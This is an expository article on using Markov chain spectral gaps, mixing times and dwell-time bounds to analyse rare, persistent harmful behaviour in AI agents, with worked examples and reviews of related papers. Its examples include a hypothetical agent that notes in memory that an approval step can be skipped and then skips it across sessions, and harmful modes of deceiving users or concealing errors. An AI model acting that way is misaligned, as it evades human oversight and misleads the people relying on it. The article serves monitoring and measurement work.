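# Spectral gaps and mixing times as tools for reasoning about rare harmful behaviour in AI systems

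## Markov chains, spectral gaps and mixing times in plain terms

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states one step at a time, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Its spectral gap, computed from those probabilities, measures how fast the effect of the starting state wears off. Its mixing time is the number of steps until the starting state hardly matters. Analysts can use these ideas to study an AI system that usually behaves well but occasionally behaves badly. They treat ordinary and harmful behaviour as states, estimate how often the system moves between them, and calculate how long a bad spell lasts and how long it is until the next one.

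The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov began studying such processes in 1906. According to Pal and Mesikepp's *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), he wanted, among other things, a case where long-run averages settle down even though successive observations depend on each other. Levin and Peres's *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* traces the modern theory of mixing to the 1980s and 1990s, when work from several fields came together. Statistical physicists needed to know how long to run their simulations, computer scientists wanted algorithms that sample at random from very large sets, and mathematicians were studying card shuffling. Slow mixing is a nuisance in a physicist's simulation, but it interests anyone studying rare misbehaviour because periods of bad behaviour may last a long time in a slow chain.

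### Two agents with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical AI agents each misbehave in 10% of their steps, where a step might be one message or one tool call. Every step the first agent takes has a 10% chance of being harmful, regardless of what happened before. The second agent typically behaves well for about 1,000 steps and then misbehaves for about 111 steps in a row. An auditor who counts harmful steps in a long enough log of each agent will find about the same rate for both.

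The two agents behave very differently in short sessions. If each session is a 20-step window cut at random from the agent's long-run behaviour, the first agent produces at least one harmful step in 88% of sessions and the second in only 12%. A reviewer who reads ten separate sessions of the second agent has a 29% chance of seeing no harmful steps. But when that agent misbehaves, it usually continues until the session ends.

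Radio static produces errors in bursts, which a model with independent errors cannot reproduce. *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) instead uses a Markov chain with a good state and a bad state. In *Relationships between Gilbert-Elliot Burst Error Model Parameters and Error Statistics*, Pieper and Voran (2023) work out that model for engineers who want to set the error rate and the average burst length separately. A stationary receiver at the edge of a coverage area may get independent bit errors, while a moving one that passes behind a building gets clusters of them. The same arithmetic applies to a two-state model of an AI agent, but whether the agent's behaviour fits that model is an empirical question that evidence from radio cannot answer.

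### States, transitions and long-run shares

A state is whatever the model records about the system at a given step. The simplest model has two states, ordinary and harmful. A mode is a set of states that count as one kind of behaviour, so in the two-state chain each mode is a single state. The Markov property means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. An agent that has been in the harmful state for fifty steps is therefore just as likely to leave it as one that has just arrived. This is a strong assumption, and real agents may well violate it.

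The transition matrix lists the chance of every possible move, with one row for each present state. Write a for the entry rate, the chance per step of passing from ordinary to harmful behaviour, and b for the exit rate, the chance of passing back. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.18 the matrix is:

| Present state | Next: ordinary | Next: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − a = 0.98 | a = 0.02 |
| Harmful | b = 0.18 | 1 − b = 0.82 |

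Each row adds up to one because the agent must be in one of the states after each step. Levin and Peres introduce the same chain with a frog that hops between two lily pads, tossing a different biased coin on each.

The stationary distribution is the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run. To find it, note that over a long period entries into the harmful state must balance exits from it. If the harmful share is H, then (1 − H) × a = H × b, and solving for H gives

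prevalence = a / (a + b) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%.

Here 1.8% of all steps are entries (0.9 × 0.02) and 1.8% are exits (0.1 × 0.18). If the chain starts with these stationary probabilities, it also keeps them at every later step.

Pal and Mesikepp prove that the observed share of time a chain spends in each state converges to its stationary share whenever the chain can get from every state to every other. The theorem does not show how long this takes. It also does not cover an agent that can enter harmful behaviour but never leave it (b = 0). Such an agent eventually becomes permanently harmful, however small a is.

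### The second eigenvalue and the gap

Suppose the chance that the agent is harmful at step t is h(t). It can be harmful at the next step in two ways, by entering now or by having been there already and staying:

h(t+1) = a × (1 − h(t)) + (1 − b) × h(t) = a + (1 − a − b) × h(t).

Subtracting the prevalence from both sides leaves something simpler. The distance between h(t) and the prevalence shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a − b, at every step:

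h(t) − a/(a+b) = (1 − a − b)^t × (h(0) − a/(a+b)).

That factor is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix scales some pattern without changing its shape. The stationary distribution is one such pattern, and its eigenvalue is 1 because a step of the chain does not change it. The remaining eigenvalues belong to departures from the stationary distribution. With two states, the only possible departure is too much probability on one state and equally too little on the other. In the example, each step keeps 80% of that excess, so the second eigenvalue is 0.8.

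The spectral gap is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue. For a two-state chain it equals a + b, which is 0.2 here. A small gap means that something in the chain changes slowly. The relaxation time is one divided by the gap, or 5 steps here, and is the natural unit for measuring how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The table shows the chance of being harmful after t steps for each starting state.

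| Steps | Start in ordinary | Start in harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 10.1% |

In both columns, the distance to 10% shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, so about a third of it is left after one relaxation time of five steps (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The columns still look very different because an ordinary start is 10 percentage points away from 10%, while a harmful start is 90 points away.

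The forecast probability that an agent is in the harmful state moves gradually towards 10%, as does the share of harmful agents in a large group that all started in the same state. Each individual agent is still wholly in one state or the other at every step.

### Episodes, waits and what the gap leaves out

An episode is one unbroken stay in the harmful mode, and its length in steps is the dwell time. Every episode lasts at least one step, and after each step it continues with chance 1 − b. The mean dwell time m therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − b) × m, which gives m = 1/b, or 5.6 steps in the example. Dwell times vary widely, with about half of episodes ending within three or four steps and one in twenty lasting longer than 15.

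By the same argument an ordinary spell lasts 1/a = 50 steps on average. The mean time from the start of one episode to the start of the next is therefore

1/a + 1/b = 50 + 5.6 = 55.6 steps.

These formulas distinguish the two agents introduced at the start of the section. All three chains in the table below have a prevalence of 10%. The first row is the agent with independent slips, the second is the worked example, and the last is the agent with long episodes.

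| a | b | Gap | Relaxation time | Mean dwell time | Mean time between episode starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 100 | 111 | 1,111 |

In the first row a + b = 1 and the second eigenvalue is zero, so the state after one step does not depend on the starting state. Pieper and Voran compute the correlation between errors at consecutive steps, which for the two-state model equals 1 − a − b, the second eigenvalue. They also define a relative burst length, which is the mean burst length divided by the mean for independent errors at the same overall rate. In the worked example that is 5.6 / 1.1 ≈ 5, and algebra shows that for two states it always equals the relaxation time. So a relaxation time of 5 means that episodes last five times as long, on average, as they would if failures occurred independently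 at the same rate.

The gap by itself does not fix how rare the harm is. A chain with a = 0.0002 and b = 0.1998 also has a gap of 0.2 and a relaxation time of 5 steps, yet its prevalence is 0.1% and its episodes start about 5,005 steps apart. When harm is rare, a contributes almost nothing to a + b, and the gap is close to the exit rate alone. It then describes how quickly episodes end and is nearly useless for predicting when the next will begin. Anyone who knows both the gap and the prevalence can recover the two rates:

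a = prevalence × gap, and b = (1 − prevalence) × gap.

Pieper and Voran's radio model also allows for a bad state that produces an error only some of the time. If an agent in the harmful mode did something visibly harmful at only half its steps, the average run of visible failures in the worked example would drop to 1.7 steps, although the average episode would still last 5.6. An analyst who treated each visible run as a whole episode would overestimate the exit rate by a factor of more than three.

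### Total variation distance and mixing time

When a chain has more than two states, a single percentage can't describe its distribution, so the theory needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. If the distance is 0.05, the two probabilities of finding the chain in any given set of states differ by at most five percentage points. The lecture notes *Modern aspects of Markov chains* (2025) use total variation distance as the most natural choice for probabilists, and describe relative entropy and some other measures as legitimate alternatives.

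The mixing time is the number of steps until the total variation distance from the stationary distribution is below some threshold, whichever state the chain started in. Levin and Peres use 1/4 as the standard threshold. The value is arbitrary, but with 1/4, running the chain for another mixing time at least halves the guaranteed distance.

In the two-state chain, the distance is the difference in the chance of harm. After t steps from a harmful start, it is 0.9 × 0.8^t. This first drops below 1/4 at step 6 (0.236), so the mixing time is 6 steps. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the mixing time is 21 steps.

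If the agent starts in the ordinary mode, its distance from the stationary distribution is 0.1 × 0.8^t. This is below the standard threshold of 1/4 even at step zero, so the agent counts as "mixed" before it has ever visited the harmful mode. Total variation weighs states by probability, so a mode with little probability can add only a little distance. For rare harm, the mixing time therefore mostly measures recovery from a start inside the harmful mode, not how long a tester must wait to see that mode.

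Relaxation time and mixing time are close in this small chain (5 and 6 steps), but they can differ much more in larger ones. Levin and Peres give the example of shuffling n cards by repeatedly swapping two chosen at random. The relaxation time is n/2, or 26 swaps for a full deck, whereas the mixing time grows in proportion to n log n. The gap still bounds the mixing time in chains with many states, but the bounds can be loose when some states are very rare.

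### Reversible chains and chains that alternate

A chain is reversible if, in the long run, each transition is as frequent as its reverse. Once such a chain has settled, a recording of it has the same statistics played backwards as forwards. Every two-state chain with both rates above zero is reversible, because entries into each state have to balance exits from it. A chain with three states may not be reversible. For example, if an agent always goes from ordinary to harmful to refusing and back to ordinary, a recording played backwards would show the states in the opposite order.

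Reversibility guarantees that all the eigenvalues are real numbers, so they can be ordered from largest to smallest. Without reversibility, some may be complex, and "second-largest" needs a more careful definition.

An eigenvalue near −1 can also slow convergence, even in a reversible chain. For example, an agent might alternate between drafting and checking, switching with probability 0.95 at each step. The second eigenvalue is then 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.9. If the agent starts in drafting, the probability that it is drafting is 5% after one step, 90.5% after two and 13.6% after three. It is still 67% after ten steps and 34% after eleven, compared with 50% in the long run.

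The absolute gap of a chain is one minus the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, leaving out the eigenvalue 1. For this chain it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the relaxation time is 10 steps. The spectral gap is 1 − (−0.9) = 1.9, which would be misleading as a measure of how fast the chain settles, so Levin and Peres define relaxation time through the absolute gap. The distinction usually makes no difference when no eigenvalue is close to −1.

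In the extreme case, the swings never die down. Pal and Mesikepp describe a walker on a ring of six numbered points who moves to one of the two neighbouring points at each step. If the walker starts at point 1, the chance of being at point 5 is about one third after 50 steps but zero after 51, because every step leads from an odd number to an even one or back. This chain has an eigenvalue of exactly −1 and an absolute gap of zero, yet in the long run the walker still spends one sixth of the time at each point.

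The standard fix is to use a "lazy" version of the chain, which stays put with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as usual. This moves every eigenvalue halfway towards 1, so −0.9 becomes 0.05 and the alternation disappears.

The plain gap is the right one to use for persistent misbehaviour, because the absolute gap can be small even when neither state lasts long. The drafting agent has a small absolute gap, yet its average stay in either state is barely more than one step. Alternation cannot arise in a two-state chain where harm has a low entry rate, since with a = 0.02 the second eigenvalue cannot fall below −0.02. It is a risk in larger models, especially those whose states record whether the user or the system is speaking, because strict turn-taking produces an eigenvalue of −1. Counting a complete exchange as one step avoids this.

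### Metastable modes

A mode is metastable if the chain settles quickly inside it but takes much longer to leave. Levin and Peres describe a search procedure that behaves this way. A climber who looks for the highest point of a landscape by always moving uphill can get stuck on a minor summit, so the procedure allows occasional downhill moves, which become rarer the bigger the drop. In one version, a proposed drop of three units goes ahead once in a thousand tries. The climber reaches the minor summit quickly and may then stay there for a very long time, even though the long-run share of time spent there is small. In that version, a summit two units below the highest one gets a hundredth of the highest one's share.

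A small example shows how such a mode appears in the eigenvalues. Suppose harmful behaviour has two variants, such as deceiving the user and concealing an error. At each step, an agent in either variant has a 0.4 chance of switching to the other and a 0.01 chance of returning to ordinary behaviour, while an agent behaving ordinarily has a 0.00005 chance of entering each variant. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.9899 and 0.19.

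The smallest eigenvalue governs how quickly the difference between the two variants fades. After three steps in the harmful mode, less than 1% of the information about which variant came first remains. The eigenvalue 0.9899 governs movement between ordinary and harmful behaviour and corresponds to a relaxation time of 99 steps. Harmful episodes last 100 steps on average and start about 10,100 steps apart, so the prevalence is just under 1%. A 1,000-step test that begins in ordinary behaviour has a less than 10% chance of entering the harmful mode.

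## Choosing the states and checking the assumptions

The chains above had known states and probabilities, but for a real agent the analyst has to define the states before counting transitions in a log of messages, tool calls and file changes. The three main choices in research on language models are all the text in the model's context, one label per conversation turn, or everything an agent retains between steps. Detailed states make the Markov property more plausible but leave too little data about each state. Coarse states have plenty of data, but their labels may omit something that affects what happens next.

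| Choice of state | Markov property | Number of states | Estimating the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole token context | Exact while the model writes alone | About T^K | Hopeless by counting |
| One label per turn | An approximation that needs testing | Two or a few | Easy if both labels are common |
| Everything the agent retains | Exact if the record is complete | Thousands or more, many seen once | Feasible only in small tasks |

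### The whole context as the state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its probabilities for the next token depend only on the tokens in its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to write any such model as a Markov chain. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the window holds K, the states are all the sequences of up to K tokens, and there are about T^K of them. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one, so the chain eventually moves only among full-length sequences. The paper proves that the chain has a unique stationary distribution.

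They also bound how fast the chain approaches it. After n steps, with n at least K, the probability of any particular state differs from its stationary probability by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows written so far, and ε is the smallest probability of going from one full context to another in exactly K steps.

The toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Its training data was 40 digits that followed a rule based on whether the previous three added up to an even number. Raising the sampling temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature 1 the chain converged in about 300 steps, and at temperature 2 it took 30. At 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps. The same weights can therefore produce a chain that mixes quickly or hardly at all, so a spectral gap estimated at one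 temperature may not hold at another.

For a model of realistic size, the bound is useless. From any full context, the probabilities of all T^K possible next windows add up to one, so the smallest of them cannot exceed 1/T^K. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a window of 2,048, so ε is below 10^−9628. Bringing the bound down to 1/4 takes about 0.7/ε windows, or more than 10^9631 tokens. Even then, the bound would limit the error only for a single context, and errors can add up across the enormous number of contexts in a harmful mode. ε also depends on the least likely passage of text the model could write, whether or not that passage is harmful, so it can be tiny even in a model that leaves harmful behaviour within two sentences.

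The stationary distribution also describes a model that writes forever without interruption, whereas real models stop. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) points out that a chain with an absorbing state (one it never leaves, such as the end of a text) is never irreducible, meaning that it cannot get from every state to every other. Users and tools also insert text that the model did not choose. The token-level chain shows that a Markov description exists in principle, but nobody can compute the chain's gap.

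### Labels and retained states

At the other extreme, each state is a single label for a whole turn. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, put series of related questions to language models and gave each answer one of two labels, such as refusal or no refusal. That leaves only two transition rates, which they estimate by counting. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, use the same kind of chain for two copies of a model that debate a choice, with agreement and disagreement as the states.

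Both teams had the models pick the most likely token every time, so rerunning a conversation would give much the same result. The randomness in their chains therefore comes from the variety of questions and conversations. An exit rate of 0.2 means that one in five conversations with a given label changes label at the next turn. If an agent samples its tokens, its test results reflect both this variety and chance within each run.

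*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's state as all the information it retains at a given step, which may include goals, summaries, code, files and the results of tool calls. If the record is complete and nothing outside it changes, the next step depends only on the state by construction. But estimating a transition probability requires seeing the same state many times. Song and colleagues logged an agent that fits formulas to data. Its state was a single formula, yet only 2,551 of 7,484 states came up more than once. A coding agent whose state includes a repository and a page of notes will almost never return to exactly the same state.

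*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, software that groups the steps of an agent's log by features such as the tool used, whether the step is a retry and any error code. The groups become states such as "plan" or "retry". With an added label for harm, this is probably the most practical starting point for an agent, but like any grouping it merges states that differ.

### When merging breaks the Markov property

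Merging states is harmless under a condition called strong lumpability, which Kemeny and Snell identified and *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out. For every pair of labels, all the states under the first label must have the same total probability of moving to states under the second. The merged process is then a Markov chain whatever the original chain's starting distribution. If the condition fails, the merged process is not a Markov chain for at least some starting distributions.

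The earlier example with two variants of harmful behaviour satisfies this condition because deception and concealment each returned to ordinary behaviour with probability 0.01 per step. Merging them gives an exact two-state chain with a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01. If concealment ended with probability 0.05 instead, the merged label would no longer have a single exit rate. The error would be small, because the agent switches between the variants with probability 0.4 per step. After a few steps both variants are about equally likely, whichever came first, and the exit rate settles near 0.03. Merging works well when the chain moves quickly among the merged states, which is one reason to look for metastable modes before choosing labels.

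*Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that most ways of merging states break the Markov property. The merged process may still need only a short memory, and *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) works out when the last k labels predict the next one as well as the full history does. In general, though, earlier labels still carry information about which hidden state the system is in.

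### One harmful label with two modes behind it

Suppose that 90% of an agent's harmful episodes are slips, which end with probability 0.5 per step and last 2 steps on average. The other 10% are entrenched episodes, perhaps because the agent has written the harmful goal into its plan. These end with probability 0.01 per step and last 100 steps on average. An episode of one kind never turns into the other. Each ordinary step leads to an episode with probability 0.001. The log records only "ordinary" or "harmful".

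The mean dwell time is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 steps. An analyst who counts transitions therefore finds an exit rate of b = 1/11.8 = 0.085. The two-state chain with that rate gives the correct prevalence, 1.2%, but gets nearly everything about individual episodes wrong. Its dwell times follow a geometric distribution, so the share of episodes that last longer than n steps is (1 − b)^n. The true share is a mixture, 0.9 × 0.5^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n.

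| Episode lasts longer than | True share | Fitted two-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 54.9% | 91.5% |
| 5 steps | 12.3% | 64.2% |
| 10 steps | 9.1% | 41.2% |
| 20 steps | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| 50 steps | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 steps | 3.7% | 0.01% |

The fitted chain predicts too few very short episodes and far too few very long ones. One episode in 27 lasts more than 100 steps, but the chain predicts one in 7,000. An episode has a 45% chance of ending after its first step. Once it has lasted more than ten steps, it has only a 1.5% chance of ending at the next, because almost all the slips are over by then. Entrenched episodes make up a tenth of all episodes but account for 85% of harmful steps. The fitted chain's relaxation time is 11.7 steps, compared with 99 for the full three-state chain.

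Biophysicists have the same problem with ion channels, proteins that open and close in a cell's membrane. Their recordings show only "open" or "closed", and several hidden states may lie behind each. According to *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp*, the number of exponential curves needed to fit the dwell times gives the minimum number of hidden states. With discrete steps, geometric curves replace the exponential ones. *Single-channel kinetics of BK (Slo1) channels* adds that a component can be missed if it is too small or too similar to another. This is a serious worry with rare harm, since a log of 20 episodes from the agent above has a 12% chance of containing no entrenched episode. *Modelling ion channels with a view towards identifiability* (Siekmann, 2025) also explains that with too many hidden states, the data cannot determine the rates.

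*Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) discusses such models for animals and treats a failure of the Markov property as a sign that the model needs more states. Here the analyst could split the harmful label by whether the agent's plan mentions the harmful goal. If nothing visible separates the two kinds, splitting the label by time since entry, say into five steps or fewer and more than five, would capture most of the difference.

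### What carries state across steps and sessions

An episode can persist only if something carries information from one step to the next. The possible carriers in a language model agent are fairly easy to list, and a new session clears only some of them.

| Carrier | How it reaches later steps | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model reads it before writing each token | A new session |
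| Summary of earlier work | It replaces text that no longer fits in the window | Discarding the summary |
| Memory files | The agent reads them in later sessions | Deleting them or restoring an old copy |
| Shared environment | Later sessions and other agents find the changed code, tickets or messages | Restoring a snapshot, if one exists |
| Changed weights | Training on past runs alters the transition probabilities themselves | Loading the earlier weights |

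Suppose an agent notes in its memory file that the approval step wastes time and can be skipped. In the next session, the agent starts with an empty context, reads the note and skips the approval again. An analyst who assumes that every session starts in the ordinary mode will record this one long episode as several short ones with independent entries. Adding "note present" to the state fixes this. It also gives the testable prediction that deleting the note should bring the entry rate back to normal.

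Separate sessions may share a prompt template, cache state or task difficulty, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* mentions, even if no session affects later ones. The paper offers a simple check. If k repeated runs all succeed more often than the k-th power of the single-run success rate, the runs are not independent.

### Checking for memory longer than one step

The simplest check on the Markov property is to split harmful steps into those that follow an ordinary step and those that follow another harmful step, then compare how often the next step is also harmful. In a two-state chain, the chance is the same for both groups. For the agent with slips and entrenched episodes, it is 55% for the first group and 95% for the second. Twenty episodes would usually be enough to see the difference, since about 11 would continue past their first step and the fitted chain predicts 18. In *Old Habits Die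 Hard*, Simhi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real models and found that turns two and three back had a small effect of their own.

Labelling errors can produce the same pattern in an agent with no extra memory. Simhi and colleagues checked 900 of their automatic labels by hand and found that 6.5% were wrong on average. If harmful and ordinary steps in the earlier chain (a = 0.02, b = 0.18) are each mislabelled at that rate, the next label is harmful 74% of the time after two harmful labels in a row, but only 28% of the time after an ordinary label and then a harmful one. More than a third of the harmful labels are false alarms, because ordinary steps are nine times as common as harmful ones and so account for most of the errors. Relabelling a sample of the steps marked harmful by hand is worthwhile before concluding that there are hidden modes.

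Another check is to square the fitted transition matrix to predict where the chain will be two steps later, and compare the prediction with the log. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to states inferred from the internal activations of reasoning models. For most of these models, the prediction was much closer to the data than it was for shuffled sequences. A process with long memory can also do better than shuffled sequences, so the paper then compares chains with one and two steps of memory, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The one-step chain scored better in most runs of the reasoning models.

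A lag of two steps may be too short to reveal a long-lived mode. For the agent with two kinds of episode, the fitted chain predicts an 84% chance of harm two steps after a harmful step, close to the true 87%. At a lag of ten steps, it predicts 41%, while the true chance is 77%. The comparison should therefore include lags as long as the episodes that matter.

TraceToChain combines two tests. One compares the time that successful runs take to reach success with the times that the fitted chain predicts. The other fits chains with one and two steps of memory and compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of two for each extra parameter. A two-state chain has two free parameters with one step of memory and four with two steps, so AIC prefers the longer memory only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that AIC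 rejected the one-step chain on all 15 artificial data sets with two-step memory, while the timing test rejected it on none. The combined test also accepted all 30 data sets that came from a one-step chain. The traces were synthetic, so the results show that the tests can work but not whether real agents pass them.

Average behaviour is easier to fit than individual behaviour. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi and colleagues used a first-order chain to predict the share of debates between two copies of a model that were in agreement at each turn. The average error was 7.06 percentage points, compared with 6.26 for a chain with two steps of memory and 12.22 for a constant share. This is decent evidence that a first-order chain describes the group as a whole. It is weaker evidence about single conversations, because a chain can fit the average curve even if it gets wrong how long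 individual conversations stay in each state.

### Checking for rates that change

The formulas for dwell times and waits assume that a and b stay constant. There is good reason to doubt this for a language model, because its context grows. In the token-level chain, the model never revisits a context shorter than the full window, so an agent's entry rate at turn 40 may differ from its entry rate at turn 2.

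An analyst can test whether the rates stay constant within a session by dividing each session into an early and a late part and estimating the rates separately. Suppose a log has 20,000 ordinary steps in each part, with 4 entries into harmful behaviour in the early part and 16 in the late part. If the entry rate were constant, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. The analyst should then use separate rates for the two parts, or add the length of the context to the state. The same comparison works for exit rates if both parts contain enough harmful episodes.

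Differences between sessions can look like persistence. Suppose half of an agent's sessions involve a task on which each step has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, and the other half contain no harm. In the pooled log, a harmful step follows another harmful step 20% of the time but follows an ordinary step only 8.9% of the time. The second eigenvalue is 0.11, even though the steps within each session are independent. Estimating the rates separately for each task removes this apparent persistence. Similarly, *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi et al.) compared answers to the same question after different previous labels.

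### Checking reversibility

Many of the simplest bounds that use the spectral gap assume a reversible chain. Vastola and Rajan suggest treating reversibility as the null hypothesis and measuring how far the data depart from it. Here are made-up counts for an agent with three labels:

| Transition | Count | Reverse transition | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to harmful | 60 | Harmful to ordinary | 20 |
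| Harmful to refusing | 45 | Refusing to harmful | 5 |
| Refusing to ordinary | 50 | Ordinary to refusing | 10 |

The agent enters and leaves each state equally often, so the counts are consistent with a settled chain. But it tends to go around the loop in one direction. Multiplying the counts around the loop gives 60 × 45 × 50 = 135,000 in that direction and 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 in the other. In a reversible chain, the two products would be about equal. This test does not require the stationary distribution, and it also works when the tester chose the starting states.

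Whether the chain is reversible depends on the choice of states. A two-state chain always is, so merging "harmful" and "refusing" into one state would hide the loop. The token-level chain is far from reversible, because the model can append a token to a full window but usually cannot return to the previous window in one step.

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Song and colleagues (revised October 2026). They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another such word, which served as a new state. Three models made 20,000 attempts each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. GPT-5 Nano's words were enough to apply the loop test to 140 triplets, and the forward and backward results agreed within measurement error.

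Song and colleagues also recorded 50,228 transitions of the formula-fitting agent, which uses several models and prompt templates. If a chain is reversible, each state can be given a number so that the logarithm of the ratio between a transition's probability and that of its reverse equals the difference between the two states' numbers. They fitted these numbers, and the predicted differences correlated with the measured log ratios at r = 0.92.

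A high correlation might partly come from the fitting, so the revision includes two controls for each task. The "floor" control sends the observed transitions to random destinations and repeats the fit. The "ceiling" control uses data of the same size simulated from a reversible chain. The revision also includes two agents with meaningless states. In these agents, the model predicts an integer, the integer seeds a random string of numbers, and that string becomes the next state.

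| Task | Pairs of states | r | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula-fitting agent | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
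| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The controls make the result more convincing for the formula-fitting agent, which is close to its ceiling. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. Two of the three added word and number tasks have only 15 and 7 pairs of states, and the third, which has plenty of data, has the lowest correlation of any meaningful task. The correlations also cover only pairs with transitions in both directions. The formula-fitting agent had another 18,935 pairs with transitions in only one direction, most of them seen once. Song and colleagues found that these mostly satisfied a looser inequality, but an irreversible process would produce one-way transitions, and the data are too sparse to rule that out.

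Song and colleagues propose detailed balance as a universal conjecture about text generation by language models. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a model asked to replace one short item with a similar one often moves between items in a nearly reversible way. None of the tasks has a harmful mode, a user or a growing conversation. The analysis also leaves out steps where the state stays the same, so it doesn't measure dwell times or the size of the spectral gap. Song and colleagues expect that reversibility may fail when an agent relies heavily on tools and its environment. An agent often can't undo actions such as deleting a backup or sending an email. For agents that take such actions, analysts should assume irreversibility until a test on their own logs suggests otherwise.

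## From a spectral gap to bounds on persistence, recurrence and recovery

In a two-state chain, the entry and exit rates determine how long episodes last, how far apart they start and how fast the effect of a harmful start fades. A chain with thousands of states has no single exit rate. But if the chain is reversible, its spectral gap and the prevalence of the harmful mode are enough to bound all three quantities.

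We write A for the harmful mode, π(x) for the stationary probability of state x, π(A) for the mode's prevalence, P(x,y) for the chance of moving from x to y in one step, and γ for the spectral gap.

### The variational formula

Give every state x a number f(x), for example 1 if the state is harmful and 0 if it is not. Once the chain has settled, f has a variance Var(f), which is half the average squared difference between two states drawn independently. Let E(f) be half the average squared difference between one step and the next:

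E(f) = ½ × the sum over all x and y of π(x) P(x,y) (f(x) − f(y))².

If E(f) is much smaller than Var(f), then f varies a lot in the long run but hardly changes from step to step. The spectral gap is the smallest value this ratio can take:

γ = minimum of E(f) / Var(f), over every f that is not constant.

This variational formula holds because, in a reversible chain, any f with mean zero is a sum of orthogonal eigenvectors. The ratio is then a weighted average of 1 − λ over the eigenvalues λ other than the leading 1, so it can't be less than one minus the second-largest eigenvalue. Putting any f into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the gap.

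### Dwell time and time between episodes

Now let f be the harm label, with f = 1 on A and f = 0 elsewhere. Its variance is π(A)(1 − π(A)). The label changes only when the chain enters or leaves A. Let Q be the exit flow, the long-run share of steps at which the chain leaves A. Entries are exactly as frequent as exits, so E(f) = ½(Q + Q) = Q. The variational formula then gives

Q ≥ γ π(A)(1 − π(A)).

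Each episode begins with one entry, so the mean time between episode starts is 1/Q:

mean time between episode starts ≤ 1 / (γ π(A)(1 − π(A))).

In a long log of N steps there are about QN episodes, which share π(A)N harmful steps between them. The mean dwell time is therefore π(A)/Q:

mean dwell time ≤ 1 / (γ(1 − π(A))).

With two states, both bounds are exact and reduce to the earlier formulas, 1/a + 1/b and 1/b. With more states, they are only upper limits. When harm is rare, 1 − π(A) is close to one, so the average episode can't last much longer than 1/γ steps.

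### The chance of a long stay

The average episode can be short even when a few episodes are very long, so it helps to bound the probability of staying in A for t steps directly. Suppose the chain starts from the stationary distribution restricted to A, which amounts to picking a harmful step at random from a long log. The derivation has three parts.

1. Delete every row and column of the transition matrix that belongs to a state outside A. The rows of the remaining matrix add up to one or less, and any shortfall is the chance of leaving. Its t-th power gives the chances of all t-step paths that never leave A.
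2. Let β be the largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix. In a reversible chain, the chance of staying t steps is a weighted average of the t-th powers of the matrix's eigenvalues. None of them exceeds β in absolute value, so the chance is at most β^t.
3. The variational formula limits β. For the smaller matrix, 1 − β is the minimum of E(f) divided by the mean of f², over functions that are zero outside A. Such a function is non-zero for at most a share π(A) of the time, so the square of its mean is at most π(A) times the mean of f² (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Its variance is therefore at least (1 − π(A)) times the mean of f², and E(f) is at least γ times the variance. Hence 1 − β ≥ γ(1 − π(A)).

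Together these give

chance of staying in A for t steps ≤ (1 − γ(1 − π(A)))^t.

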